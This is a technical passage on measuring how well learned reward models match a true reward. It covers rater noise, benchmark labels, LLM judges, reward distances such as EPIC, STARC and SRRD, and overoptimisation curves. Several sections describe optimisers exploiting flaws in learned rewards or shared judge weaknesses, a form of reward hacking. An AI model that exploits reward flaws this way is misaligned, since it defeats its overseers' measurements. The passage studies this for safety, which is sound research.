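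Some of the disagreement may come from the experts. The *reliability* of their scores is the share of the variance that reflects real differences between responses rather than noise. If two experts score the same responses and their errors are independent and equally large, the correlation between their scores estimates the reliability. Noise multiplies the true correlation by the square root of the reliability, so the engineer can correct for it by dividing the observed correlation by that square root. With a reliability of 0.7, the corrected correlation is $0.80/\sqrt{0.7}$, or about 0.96, and the angle is 17°.

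This correction more than halves the angle, but it is sensitive to errors in both the correlation and the reliability. Applied to the ends of the interval, it gives correlations of 0.86 and 1.03. No correlation can exceed 1, so the angle could be anywhere from 0° to 31°. The reliability is also an estimate. If its true value were 0.8, the corrected angle would be 27°, and if it were 0.64, the angle would be zero. Averaging the scores of five experts is safer because it raises the reliability from 0.7 to 0.92, which makes the correction smaller.

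Neither step removes errors that the experts share. Suppose all the experts like long answers and give length half as much weight as quality, and that length is unrelated to quality. A learned reward that uses the same weights could correlate almost perfectly with the averaged expert scores, but it would be 27° away from a true reward that depends only on quality.

### Flaws that a random sample misses

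A correlation averages over the sample, so it is a poor measure of rare errors. Suppose a learned reward matches the true reward except on the 0.1% of responses with a particular flaw, which it overrates by five standard deviations. The correlation between the two rewards is still 0.99, and the angle between them is 9°.

If one response in 1,000 is flawed, the chance that 300 random checks include at least one flawed response is $1 - 0.999^{300}$, or 26%. An optimiser that generates 1,000 responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward will generate at least one flawed response in 63% of its searches. If rewards are normally distributed, it will then nearly always keep a flawed response.

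If the experts check 300 responses without finding the flaw, the engineer can be 95% confident only that fewer than 1% of responses have it. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks, again without finding the flaw. The experts need far fewer checks to find it if they look at the responses the optimiser selects. In this example, they would almost certainly find it by checking the top response from each of ten searches.

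An expert check of a learned reward covers only the strength of optimisation used in the check, since a search over a million responses may find flaws in the reward that a search over 1,000 does not. Experts therefore have to repeat the check as training continues.

### How far to trust the experts

Casper and colleagues collected annotator agreement rates of 63% to 77%. If these all came from pairwise choices by equally noisy people, they would correspond to reliabilities of about 0.40 to 0.75 under the normal assumption. The 0.7 used above corresponds to 75% agreement, near the top of the range.

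Noise also limits how well any reward can do on a test against a single expert. At a reliability of 0.7, even the true reward would match the expert's choice in 82% of pairs. A learned reward that matched more often would have to reproduce some of the expert's mistakes.

Results also depend on which experts took part. In *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decision tasks, experts evaluated language models' answers. The paper acknowledges that different evaluators would produce different numbers, and that testing newer models becomes harder as the organisation loses access to the original experts. If an engineer checks one reward this year and another next year with a different panel, the difference in results may come from the change of panel. Asking the new panel to score some of the old cases would show how much the change affects the scores.

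Experts can't judge some cases at all, such as the robotic hand that raters saw only in flat images. Leaving these cases out makes the angle look more certain than it is. Suppose experts can judge 90% of cases, and the correlation on those is 0.95, which is an angle of 18°. If the two rewards are exact opposites on the other 10%, and vary as much there as elsewhere, the angle over all cases is 41°.

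### How benchmarks create their reference labels

A benchmark lets engineers reuse one set of judgements for many reward models. *RewardBench* (2024) consists of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), many of the pairs came from existing collections of judgements, and people then verified the labels. Others pair correct and buggy versions of the same program, or come from requests that a model should or should not refuse.

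Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, made the task harder by giving each prompt one correct response and three wrong ones, except in a domain for questions with several right answers. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are questions from real users that had not appeared in earlier tests. The last column shows the results of the model with the highest average in their table, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B:

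| Domain | Prompts | How the team decided which responses were correct | Score of the top model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models judged each response and had to agree; the team made spot checks | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program tested whether the response followed the instruction; the team checked that following it had not spoiled the answer | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote among answers; the team checked every case | 77.6 |
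| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applied written criteria; the team checked every case | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | A language model altered the prompt, and responses to the altered prompt counted as wrong; the team checked the method | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | The team wrote the questions with help from AI models and checked the answers | 81.2 |

The average is 84.1, and guessing would score 25 in the domains with a single correct answer. General-purpose language models used as judges scored slightly lower, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5 and Claude Opus 4 at 76.5. Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the first RewardBench.

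Nobody confirmed each label individually in the factuality and focus domains, which make up 52% of the prompts. Some factuality errors are also easy to miss. For example, one wrong answer about Test cricket mentions a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes, which a reader who doesn't know the game might accept.

Malik and colleagues chose questions with right and wrong answers because people's preferences are subjective, and they kept the safety cases conservative where users might disagree. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but it leaves out contested cases, where a learned reward may also be wrong. In most domains, a model gets full marks for scoring the correct response highest, regardless of the gaps between scores, so the result can't be converted into an angle. The exception is the ties domain, which has prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". There, the result also depends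 on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

Other benchmarks rely more on preferences. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* introduced PPE, which has 18,593 prompts. One part contains the choices of real chatbot users, and another uses existing tests with known answers. Malik and colleagues compared 17 of their own reward models and found a correlation of 0.89 between scores on RewardBench 2 and on the human-preference part of PPE. The two benchmarks thus ranked these models similarly even though their labels came from quite different procedures, but the models were closely related. Only training experiments can show whether a higher score leads to a better policy after training.

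Researchers still used RewardBench 2 in 2026, sometimes in a reduced form. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the ties domain and sets aside 100 cases from each remaining domain to develop its method. That leaves 60 test cases for precise instructions, so a score of 66% there would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

High accuracy also doesn't rule out systematic bias. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) altered test cases to trigger twelve biases, including length and sycophancy bias. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model in the table above, was highly susceptible to several of them.

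### Comparing rankings of whole runs

For a new task there may be no benchmark, and the engineer has to make do with a small number of expert judgements. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure for this situation, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. An expert ranks some runs, or compares some pairs of them, and the engineer ranks the same runs by their return under the learned reward. The coefficient is

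$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}} = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}},$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings and $Q$ the number in opposite orders. $X_0$ counts pairs that are tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ counts pairs that are tied only for the expert. The coefficient is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if they are reversed.

In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a self-driving car earns 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A policy with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably rather leave the car parked. The three outcomes and this policy make six pairs, and the other five are in the right order, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

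Including a gamble among the options helps show the size of the gaps between rewards as well as their order. Suppose the true value of a crash is −1,000 and the learned reward function gets only that value wrong. Even with this error, the correlation between true and learned returns across these four options is 0.99, because both reward functions give the crash a far lower value than everything else.

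Scaling the reward by a positive constant doesn't change the coefficient, and neither does potential shaping, as long as the two options in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking runs that differ clearly from each other, for instance by collecting them from agents partly trained on different rewards. On a 4 × 4 grid where an agent looks for food and water, coefficients from 12 runs correlated highly with those from 1,200, but a larger environment has many more ways for an agent to fail and may need far more than 12 runs.

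Seeing the coefficient helped eleven reinforcement learning practitioners choose between reward functions for the grid. Given two at a time, they picked the one that led to better policies in 65% of choices without the coefficient and 93% with it. However, the "expert" ranking they were given came from the task's own performance measure, so it had none of a real expert's noise or bias.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) used real human judgements. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, and 11 practitioners then tuned the eight weights of a reward function. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the target pad in 63% of attempts if the practitioner had seen the coefficient and in 20% if not. The size of the benefit is very uncertain because the groups had six and five practitioners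 and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points.

Once people have tuned a reward to raise the coefficient, the coefficient's final value is no longer an independent check on that reward. The same is true of Soft-TAC, a smoothed version of the coefficient that Muslimani and colleagues use to train reward models directly. In both cases, the engineer needs new comparisons to evaluate the result.

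### Tests with a handful of questions

If the engineer only wants to know whether a reward leads to the right behaviour, a few well-chosen questions may be enough. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) compares this to a driving test. A robot passes if every policy that is optimal under its reward is also optimal under the human's.

They assume that the robot acts optimally for its own reward, and that both rewards are weighted sums of the same known features. For a state $s$, let $a$ be an action that is optimal under the human's reward and $b$ one that is not. Let $\Phi^{(s,a)}$ be the discounted features that the robot collects by taking $a$ in $s$ and then following the human's optimal policy. A robot with weights $w'$ is certain to be aligned if

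$$w'\cdot\big(\Phi^{(s,a)} - \Phi^{(s,b)}\big) > 0$$

for every such combination. Most of these inequalities follow from the others, so the test can leave them out. On a small grid with a goal, ordinary ground and water, two questions suffice: whether the robot prefers reaching the goal to wandering over more ground, and whether it prefers the ground to the water.

The tester can read the weights directly, calculate them from the rewards for as many states as there are features, or ask the robot to choose between runs. Watching the robot act can never prove exact alignment, because a robot with a randomised policy might act differently next time.

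When a learned reward has known features, the engineer already has its weights, but writing the test is difficult because it requires the person's own reward. If the person can't state that reward, the engineer has to build the test from their choices. In a simulated driving task, Brown and colleagues collected 100 choices from a simulated human and turned them into a six-question test that classified every reward correctly. Accuracy hardly improved after the first 50 choices. In a pilot study with real people's choices, the resulting test was right only 72% of the time.

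A learned reward can pass the test and still be at a large angle to the true reward. In the earlier example with three responses, learned rewards of 1, −1 and 0 would pass, although they are 60° from the true reward. Brown and colleagues prove that two specially constructed environments are enough to test a rational agent across every environment with the same states and true reward. However, the tester must be able to design those environments and read the agent's entire policy in both.

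### Combining expert and model labels

Another way to save expert time is to have a language model label most of the cases. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows how misleading these labels can be if nobody corrects them. Suppose a model judge picks the better of two responses in 80% of pairs. Learned reward A is right on all of those pairs and half of the rest, so it is right on 90% overall, while learned reward B is always right. When the judge is wrong, a reward agrees with it only by making the same mistake. A therefore agrees with the judge on 90% of pairs and B on only 80%, so A scores higher against the judge's labels even though it is the worse reward.

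High agreement with experts is not enough to prevent this. If a judge agrees with experts on a share $r$ of cases, its estimate of a model's score can be off by as much as $1-r$ in either direction. Dorner and colleagues mention that the judge in one widely used chatbot test agreed with experts 85% of the time. Without further assumptions, that judge is guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 30 percentage points.

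*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the judge with a small number of expert labels. Let $s = 1$ if the expert agrees with the learned reward on a pair and 0 otherwise, and let $\tilde s$ be the same for the judge. With $N$ pairs that only the judge has labelled and $n$ pairs that both have labelled, the estimate of how often the experts agree with the learned reward is

$$\hat b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(s_j-\tilde s_j\big).$$

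The second term corrects for the judge's estimated bias. For example, the judge might agree with the learned reward on 85% of 10,000 pairs. On another 200 pairs, labelled by both the judge and experts, the judge agrees with the learned reward 86% of the time, while the experts agree with it 80% of the time. Subtracting the 6-point difference gives a corrected estimate of 79%.

The correction removes the bias but adds noise. If the judge and the experts agree on 80% of the 200 pairs, the 95% margin of error is 6.2 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for the expert labels alone. A weighted average of the two estimates, with the best weights, reduces the margin to 5.3 points, about what 220 expert labels would give without the 10,000 model labels.

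Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no labels on randomly sampled cases, no unbiased method can do better than this weighted average. Even with unlimited model labels, it makes each expert label worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $s$ and $\tilde s$. They then show that $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the experts at least half of the time but no more often than the learned reward does. Under those conditions, a model judge can save at most half of the expert labels.

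Suppose a judge makes at least as many mistakes as the learned reward it is checking. If the reward is wrong on 20% of pairs, the judge is wrong on at least 20%. Even if the judge flagged every pair the reward got wrong, it could also wrongly flag another 20% of pairs, so half of its flags would be false. In that case, an expert label combined with the judge's output would be worth 1.6 expert labels used alone.

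If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the learned reward, the limit on savings rises to a factor of 4. Dorner and colleagues expect larger savings where judging a task is much easier than doing it, or where there is plenty of data for training a specialised judge.

In experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, the best possible factor for yes-or-no labels stayed below 2, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers helped somewhat. The models tested are from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem depends only on the judge's accuracy relative to the model it judges. The theorem also applies to other cheap substitutes for experts, such as poorly instructed crowdworkers.

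Another correction uses the judge's error rates. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time both when the experts agree with the learned reward and when they don't. If the true agreement is 90%, the measured agreement will be 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%, and an engineer who knows the error rates can recover the 90% from the 74%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates these rates from cases with expert labels and shows that many more of these cases are needed if the judge is close to guessing. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds the error rates into the estimate and allows them to differ between kinds of output.

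According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), comparisons between two models are more fragile than an estimate for one, because the same correction may not suit both. An engineer faces this problem whenever training changes the policy. A judge that was right 80% of the time on the old responses may be right less often on the new ones, especially if they exploit a weakness that the judge shares with the learned reward. The engineer therefore needs expert labels for some of the new policy's responses.

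## Estimating reward distance by sampling in large environments

In tasks with many steps, an engineer has to remove potential shaping before comparing the learned reward with the true one. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that anyone who can evaluate the true reward can estimate θ directly, even in large environments. So far, the estimates have been too inaccurate to use in a stopping rule. When Skalse and colleagues tried the calculation on a simulated robot arm, they estimated an angle of about 53° between two rewards that rank all policies alike.

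### Estimating a STARC distance from samples

In a small environment, a computer can calculate a STARC distance exactly. For larger ones, Skalse and colleagues describe an approximation that uses VAL, the canonical form that compares each action with the usual behaviour of a fixed policy:

1. Choose a policy, such as one that acts at random, and keep it fixed.
2. For each of the two rewards, train a neural network to predict $V(s)$, the return that this policy collects from state $s$. After each step, training moves the prediction towards the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times the prediction for the next state.
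3. Sample $N$ transitions and calculate $c_i = R(s,a,s') - V(s) + \gamma V(s')$ for each. If the environment is random, average this over several next states.
4. Divide each reward's values by their root-mean-square and measure how far apart the results are:

$$\hat d = \sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{c_{1,i}}{\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_j c_{1,j}^2}} - \frac{c_{2,i}}{\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_j c_{2,j}^2}}\right)^{2}}.$$

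The formula doesn't contain the number of states, because the $L_2$ norm of $n$ numbers is $\sqrt n$ times their root-mean-square, and the factor $\sqrt n$ cancels when one norm is divided by another. The same calculation therefore works when states are continuous and there are infinitely many transitions. Estimating the feasible set, by contrast, takes more demonstrations as the number of states grows.

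The distance $\hat d$ converts to the angle $\theta$ between the two VAL forms through $\cos\theta = 1 - \hat d^2/2$. This angle matches the projected angle in the stopping rule only up to constant factors.

Sampling transitions evenly requires a simulator that can start in any state, because a physical robot only provides transitions from states it has visited. The true reward is harder to obtain, and the procedure needs it both to train one of the two networks and to score the sampled transitions. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 460 steps ahead still has about 1% of the weight of an immediate one. An engineer who estimated $V$ without a network, using ten 460-step runs from each of the two states in 100 transitions, would need 920,000 values of the true reward. An expert would take about 2,600 hours to provide them at ten seconds each.

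A network needs fewer values because it can generalise between similar states, and experts could score whole runs or compare actions instead of scoring single steps. But in each case, experts still have to provide information that the calculation assumes is already available.

Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can rarely compare a learned reward with the true reward outside benchmarks. They suggest instead measuring the distances between reward models trained with different methods or data and looking for clusters, since a result that several methods reach is more likely to be correct. This is reasonable if the methods make different mistakes, but models trained on feedback from the same biased raters could form a tight cluster far from the true reward.

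### The test on a robot arm

Skalse and colleagues tested the sampling procedure on Reacher, where a simulated arm moves its fingertip to a target. Eleven continuous numbers describe the state and two describe the action. The true reward penalises distance from the target and large actions. They estimated how far four other rewards were from it:

| Reward compared with the true one | Distance it should have | Estimated distance | Angle implied by the estimate |
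|---|---|---|---|
| True reward plus random potential shaping | 0 | 0.8968 | 53° |
| True reward plus a second, less important target | Small | 1.2570 | 78° |
| Random reward | About 1.41 | 1.3778 | 87° |
| True reward with its sign reversed | 2 | 1.706 | 117° |

The four rewards are in the expected order, but the estimated distances are very inaccurate. The reward with a second target should be similar to the true one, yet its estimated distance is only 0.12 less than that of a random reward. The table has no error bars, so it is unclear how reliably the procedure would separate those two if repeated. The table also omits two other rewards that the team had designed. One differed from the true reward only on impossible transitions, and the other rewarded nearness to the target with a differently shaped peak.

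Skalse and colleagues attribute the errors to noise. The calculation adds absolute differences, so random errors in either direction increase the total. This can explain why the first distance is too large, but not why the last one is too small. Reversing a reward's sign also reverses the sign of its canonical form, so the correct distance in the last row is exactly 2.

A more complete explanation is that independent noise makes any two rewards look less related than they are. It pulls the correlation towards zero, the angle towards 90° and the distance towards $\sqrt 2$ (about 1.41). All four results fit this pattern.

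Much of this noise likely comes from the value networks. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of −0.2 at every step adds up to a value of −20. A 1% error in the predicted value is then 0.2, as large as the reward for one step. The errors at $s$ and $s'$ partly cancel if they are similar, but what remains can still be large compared with the small differences between actions that the distance is meant to measure.

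Suppose an engineer used the estimate of 53° in the stopping rule. Training would stop once the path had turned by more than 37°, because the learned return would then be rising at less than 80% of its fastest possible rate per unit of movement. The true angle is 0°, so there was no reason to stop. In the chatbot example, the rate falls to half its maximum at the first turn, so training would stop there with a learned return of 2/3. If the learned reward were exactly right, the best policy would have earned a return of 1.

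Independent noise inflates estimates of angles below 90°, which wastes reward but keeps the rule's guarantee. Shared errors could have the opposite effect. If both value networks fail in the same way in the same region, the two canonical rewards will look more alike than they are.

An engineer could measure part of the noise without knowing the true reward by adding random shaping to the learned reward and estimating the distance between the two versions. The true distance is zero, so any estimate above zero is error. This check doesn't measure error from the value network for the true reward, which is probably less accurate because it has fewer labels to learn from.

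### Why EPIC fails when few transitions are observed

EPIC needs no value functions. It removes shaping by subtracting the average reward for leaving a state, and its sampled version estimates that average from $N$ randomly chosen pairs of a state $x$ and an action $u$:

$$\hat C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_{(x,u)}R(s',u,x) - \frac1N\sum_{(x,u)}R(s,u,x) - \frac{\gamma}{N^2}\sum_{(x,\cdot)}\sum_{(x',u)}R(x,u,x').$$

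Each randomly chosen state $x$ serves as a destination from $s$ and from $s'$, whether or not the system could reach it. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* uses a 10 × 10 grid to show how few of these moves are possible. The grid has 100 squares, so there are at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, even with one action. An agent that can move only up, down, left or right can make fewer than 400.

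In a grid of 100 squares with four actions, EPIC averages 400 values for leaving a square, one for each combination of action and destination. If every action has a definite outcome, only four of those values belong to possible moves. The fraction of values that belong to possible moves is one divided by the number of states, so in a grid of a million squares it is one in a million.

A neural network's outputs for the other 396 moves may be arbitrary. If the engineer has recorded only transitions and their rewards, those 396 values are missing. The sampled formula then sums the few recorded rewards but still divides by $N$.

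Suppose a state has eight possible destinations and the data include moves to two of them. Raising the state's potential by 10 lowers the reward for each of these moves by 10. The sum of the observed rewards falls by 20, so the average, computed by dividing that sum by eight, falls by only 2.5. Subtracting this average from each reward removes 2.5 of the shaping and leaves 7.5.

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* calculated the canonical reward of one transition 1,000 times in a simulation with eight states and random potentials of up to 20. When all transitions were observed, the result was the same every time, as it should be. Its standard deviation rose to 2.84 when about 33% of transitions were missing and to 7.36 when about 77% were missing, compared with an unshaped reward of only 1.

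Dividing by the number of observed moves instead of $N$ would correct the average, but EPIC's remaining terms would still cancel only if every state led to the same set of destinations. In a grid, each square has different neighbours, so some of the neighbours' potentials would stay in the result.

### The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* proposes a distance that removes these leftovers, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD). Let $\bar R(X,Y)$ be the average reward for moving from $X$ to $Y$ with a random action, where $X$ and $Y$ can each be a single state or a set of states. The canonical form of SRRD has four more terms than EPIC's:

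$$\begin{aligned}C_{\text{SRRD}}(R)(s,a,s') = {}& R(s,a,s') - \bar R(s,S_2) + \gamma\,\bar R(s',S_1) - \gamma\,\bar R(S_3,S_4)\\ & - \gamma\,\bar R(S_2,S_6) + \gamma^2\,\bar R(S_1,S_5) - \gamma^2\,\bar R(S_4,S_5) + \gamma\,\bar R(S_3,S_6).\end{aligned}$$

$S_1$ contains states that follow $s'$, and $S_2$ contains states that follow $s$ and don't end the run. $S_3$ contains all starting states in the data, and $S_4$ contains the states that follow them. $S_5$ and $S_6$ contain the states that follow those in $S_1$ and $S_2$, respectively.

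The first line removes the potentials of $s$ and $s'$ but leaves those of $S_1$ to $S_4$. The second line cancels these, and the potentials of $S_5$ and $S_6$ that it introduces also cancel because each appears twice with opposite signs. The final step uses the same correlation formula as EPIC.

Only the last two terms pair states with destinations that followed other states, so they are the most likely to need transitions that are missing from the data. The data should still contain some of the transitions they need, because $S_3$ includes $S_2$ and $S_4$ includes $S_1$.

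The paper divides the shaping that each method fails to remove by the largest canonical reward that the method could produce. Let $M$ be the largest potential and $Z$ the largest unshaped reward. If the data include nearly all the moves that the environment's dynamics allow, this ratio is at most $M/Z$ for EPIC, $2M/(3Z)$ for DARD and $M/(3Z)$ for SRRD. SRRD has the smallest bound, but the theoretical case for it is weaker than this suggests.

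However, the worst-case bound on the leftover shaping is $2M$ for all three methods. SRRD's ratio is smaller only because its formula has more terms, which allows a larger canonical reward in the denominator. The paper acknowledges that the theorem may not predict how the methods rank in practice.

Experiments on a 20 × 20 grid and a version of the Bouncing Balls task provide better evidence. They compared a reward with a shaped copy of it, so the correct distance was always zero, and sampled transitions from between 1 and 2,000 runs. SRRD's estimate approached zero with fewer observed transitions than EPIC's or DARD's. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, the samples covered less than 10% of conceivable transitions, and EPIC did almost as badly as comparing the rewards without canonicalisation.

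This first test checks only whether a distance recognises equivalent rewards, and a formula that always returned zero would pass it. A second experiment required the distances to tell rewards apart. For each new reward, a program found the most similar rewards in a labelled set and guessed which agent it belonged to. The table shows the percentage of correct guesses for hand-written rewards in five of the seven domains:

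| Domain | No canonicalisation | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 69.8 | 69.3 | 70.0 | 75.8 |
| Bouncing Balls | 46.5 | 47.3 | 52.0 | 55.2 |
| StarCraft II (combat game) | 65.5 | 67.4 | 69.5 | 76.5 |
| Robomimic (robot manipulation) | 78.2 | 80.3 | 79.5 | 82.4 |
| MIMIC-IV (hospital records) | 53.5 | 56.5 | 57.3 | 59.2 |

The experiments covered 28 combinations of domain and reward type, including rewards that three inverse reinforcement learning methods inferred from behaviour. Average accuracy was 73.6% for SRRD, 70.0% for DARD, 69.9% for EPIC and 67.3% with no canonicalisation. SRRD was significantly better than EPIC in 22 combinations and significantly better than DARD in 24.

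SRRD is therefore a modest but fairly consistent improvement for comparing recorded rewards. However, the classification test depends only on finding the right neighbours, so its results could stay the same even if all the distances were too large, as in Reacher. The researchers did not run the test with a known correct distance in the large environments, where they could not calculate what share of transitions they had observed.

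Neither experiment included a STARC distance. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* objects that STARC's value functions can take about as much computation as training a policy, which reward distances were supposed to avoid. The Reacher result supports this objection, since the value networks probably added much of the error as well as much of the computation. But SRRD also takes a lot of computation, on the order of a billion operations for 1,000 transitions and 1,000 state-action pairs, compared with a million for EPIC. SRRD also does not remove S′-redistribution, so it lacks STARC's guarantee that two rewards at distance zero rank policies identically.

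Skalse and colleagues point out that the value function could come from a different environment, designed to make the value function easy to calculate. This would reduce the computation but lose the same guarantee. Redistributed rewards average out only under the original environment's probabilities, so using a value function from another environment would make some equivalent rewards come out as different.

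### Projections, occupancy measures and infinite state spaces

The stopping rule uses the projected angle, so the ideal canonical form would be the exact projection $M$. Skalse and colleagues left exact projections out of their large comparison of distances because they took too much computation, even though the environments had only 32 states. VAL is the practical substitute, but converting a VAL angle into a safe bound on the projected angle requires constants that nobody has calculated for a large environment.

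The rule also depends on how far each training step moves the occupancy measure. Calculating this exactly requires solving one linear equation per state, and dividing each of Reacher's eleven state variables into just ten intervals would give 100 billion states.

The alternative is to run both policies and count how often each takes each action in each state. Noise in these counts makes the occupancy measure appear to move more than it did. Suppose a task has a single step and many possible actions, and training moves the occupancy measure by 0.01. If the engineer estimates each policy's frequencies from 1,000 runs, noise alone produces an apparent movement of about $\sqrt{2/1000}$, or 0.045. The total estimate is then about 0.046, 4.6 times the true value.

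The learned return would then seem to rise 4.6 times more slowly per unit of movement than it does. Even on the steepest part of the path, the rule would stop training for any θ above about 13°. Multiplying estimates from two separate batches of runs removes this bias, but each result is still noisy. Checking less often makes the movement larger relative to the noise, but the true return could drop before the next check.

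Counting fails completely when states are continuous, because two runs almost never visit the same state. Two batches of runs from one policy would look as different as runs from two unrelated policies. So the engineer has to group similar states, and the grouping determines how large a step appears.

Another obstacle is that the theorems of Skalse et al. and Karwowski et al. assume finitely many states and actions. In a finite environment, all ways of measuring the size of a reward agree up to constant factors, which is why one STARC distance can bound the regret. Those constants may not exist when states are continuous.

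For example, suppose a learned reward is wrong by 1 on a millionth of the state space and correct everywhere else. Its root-mean-square error is 0.001. This average approaches zero as the region shrinks, but a policy that can stay in the region still receives a reward that is wrong by 1 at every step.

Gleave and colleagues extend their EPIC bound to continuous spaces by assuming that the rewards cannot change abruptly between nearby transitions. The bound then replaces the coverage factor $K$ with a measure of how far the sampled transitions are from those of the optimal policies. An engineer would still have to know how sharply the true reward can change and how the optimal policies behave.

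### Which obstacles remain for language models

Many of these problems disappear when a chatbot's whole response counts as a single step. Without a next state, there are no impossible transitions and no S′-redistribution. Shaping only adds a constant for each prompt, which the engineer can remove by subtracting the average reward for that prompt, so there is no value network to train.

This also avoids the likely cause of the errors in Reacher. Subtracting an average of only a few responses shrinks the two rewards' covariance and variances by the same factor, so the correlation hardly changes. The remaining error is mainly the sampling error and noise of the expert scores.

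Measuring how far a policy has moved is also easier, because a language model gives the exact probability of any response it generates. But the original stopping rule weights all responses equally when it measures movement. There are about $10^{940}$ possible sequences of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so any particular long answer has a tiny probability, and a few short stock replies would dominate the total. The weighted version by Liu, Sun and Zheng is more suitable, because the engineer can estimate its $\chi^2$ divergence from ratios of known probabilities. However, those ratios can become very large for long responses, and then rare samples dominate the estimate.

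The theorems for finite environments formally apply to responses of limited length, and one of their constants becomes small. If each reward differs by 1 between its best and worst responses, the worst-case normalised regret is at most twice the largest difference between the two rewards' centred values. But that is the largest difference over all possible responses, and a sample can easily miss it.

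The engineer still does not know the true reward, and treating a response as one step does not help when a chatbot holds a long conversation or uses tools to complete a task. Each message or tool call changes what can happen next, so the engineer again needs value functions over many steps and true rewards for situations that only the new policy reaches.

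## Experiments that optimise a learned reward and measure the true one

Nobody has the true reward for a real chatbot, but researchers can choose one for an experiment. They take a large reward model that already exists and treat its scores as the truth. This is the *gold reward*, and the experiment has four steps:

1. A language model writes pairs of responses, and the researchers label the one with the higher gold reward as better.
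2. They train a second reward model, usually a smaller one, on these labels. This is the learned reward.
3. They optimise a policy for the learned reward.
4. At many points along the way, they score the policy's responses with the gold reward.

Gold scores cost much less than human ratings, so researchers can afford to track the true return throughout a training run. Any gap that develops between the learned and gold scores comes from learning the reward with a limited network and a limited number of labels.

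These experiments do not measure the gap between the gold reward and what people want. If the gold reward gives higher scores to long answers, a policy that learns to pad its answers counts as a success. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the learned one, to imitate human preferences that are too complex for the learned network to capture. But two networks trained on similar text may share weaknesses that a person would not have. The experiments therefore probably understate the error of a reward learned from people.

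### The first overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this design for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using models of the GPT-3 generation. Their gold reward had 6 billion parameters, and their learned rewards had between 3 million and 3 billion. They labelled 100,000 pairs with the gold reward and kept 10% for testing.

The experiments optimised the learned reward in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt, and the one with the highest learned reward becomes the answer. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, changes the policy's weights. For both methods, the distance $d$ that the policy moved is the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 6 for 1,000 responses and 10 for 60,000.

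The gold reward first rose and then fell, along curves that they fitted with two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

A larger $\alpha$ makes the gold reward rise faster at the start, and a larger $\beta$ makes it turn down sooner. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, the peak gold reward is 1 and occurs at $d = 2$, which takes about 150 responses per prompt. Halving $\beta$ doubles both the distance to the peak and its height. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, so its position is even more sensitive to $\beta$.

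Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. That prediction is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen. Their formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near the start of optimisation, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they tolerated more optimisation. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for all sizes. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced the gap between the two scores, but $\alpha$ and $\beta$ did not change in a regular way. Quadrupling the data brought a substantial improvement, but going through the same data four times brought none.

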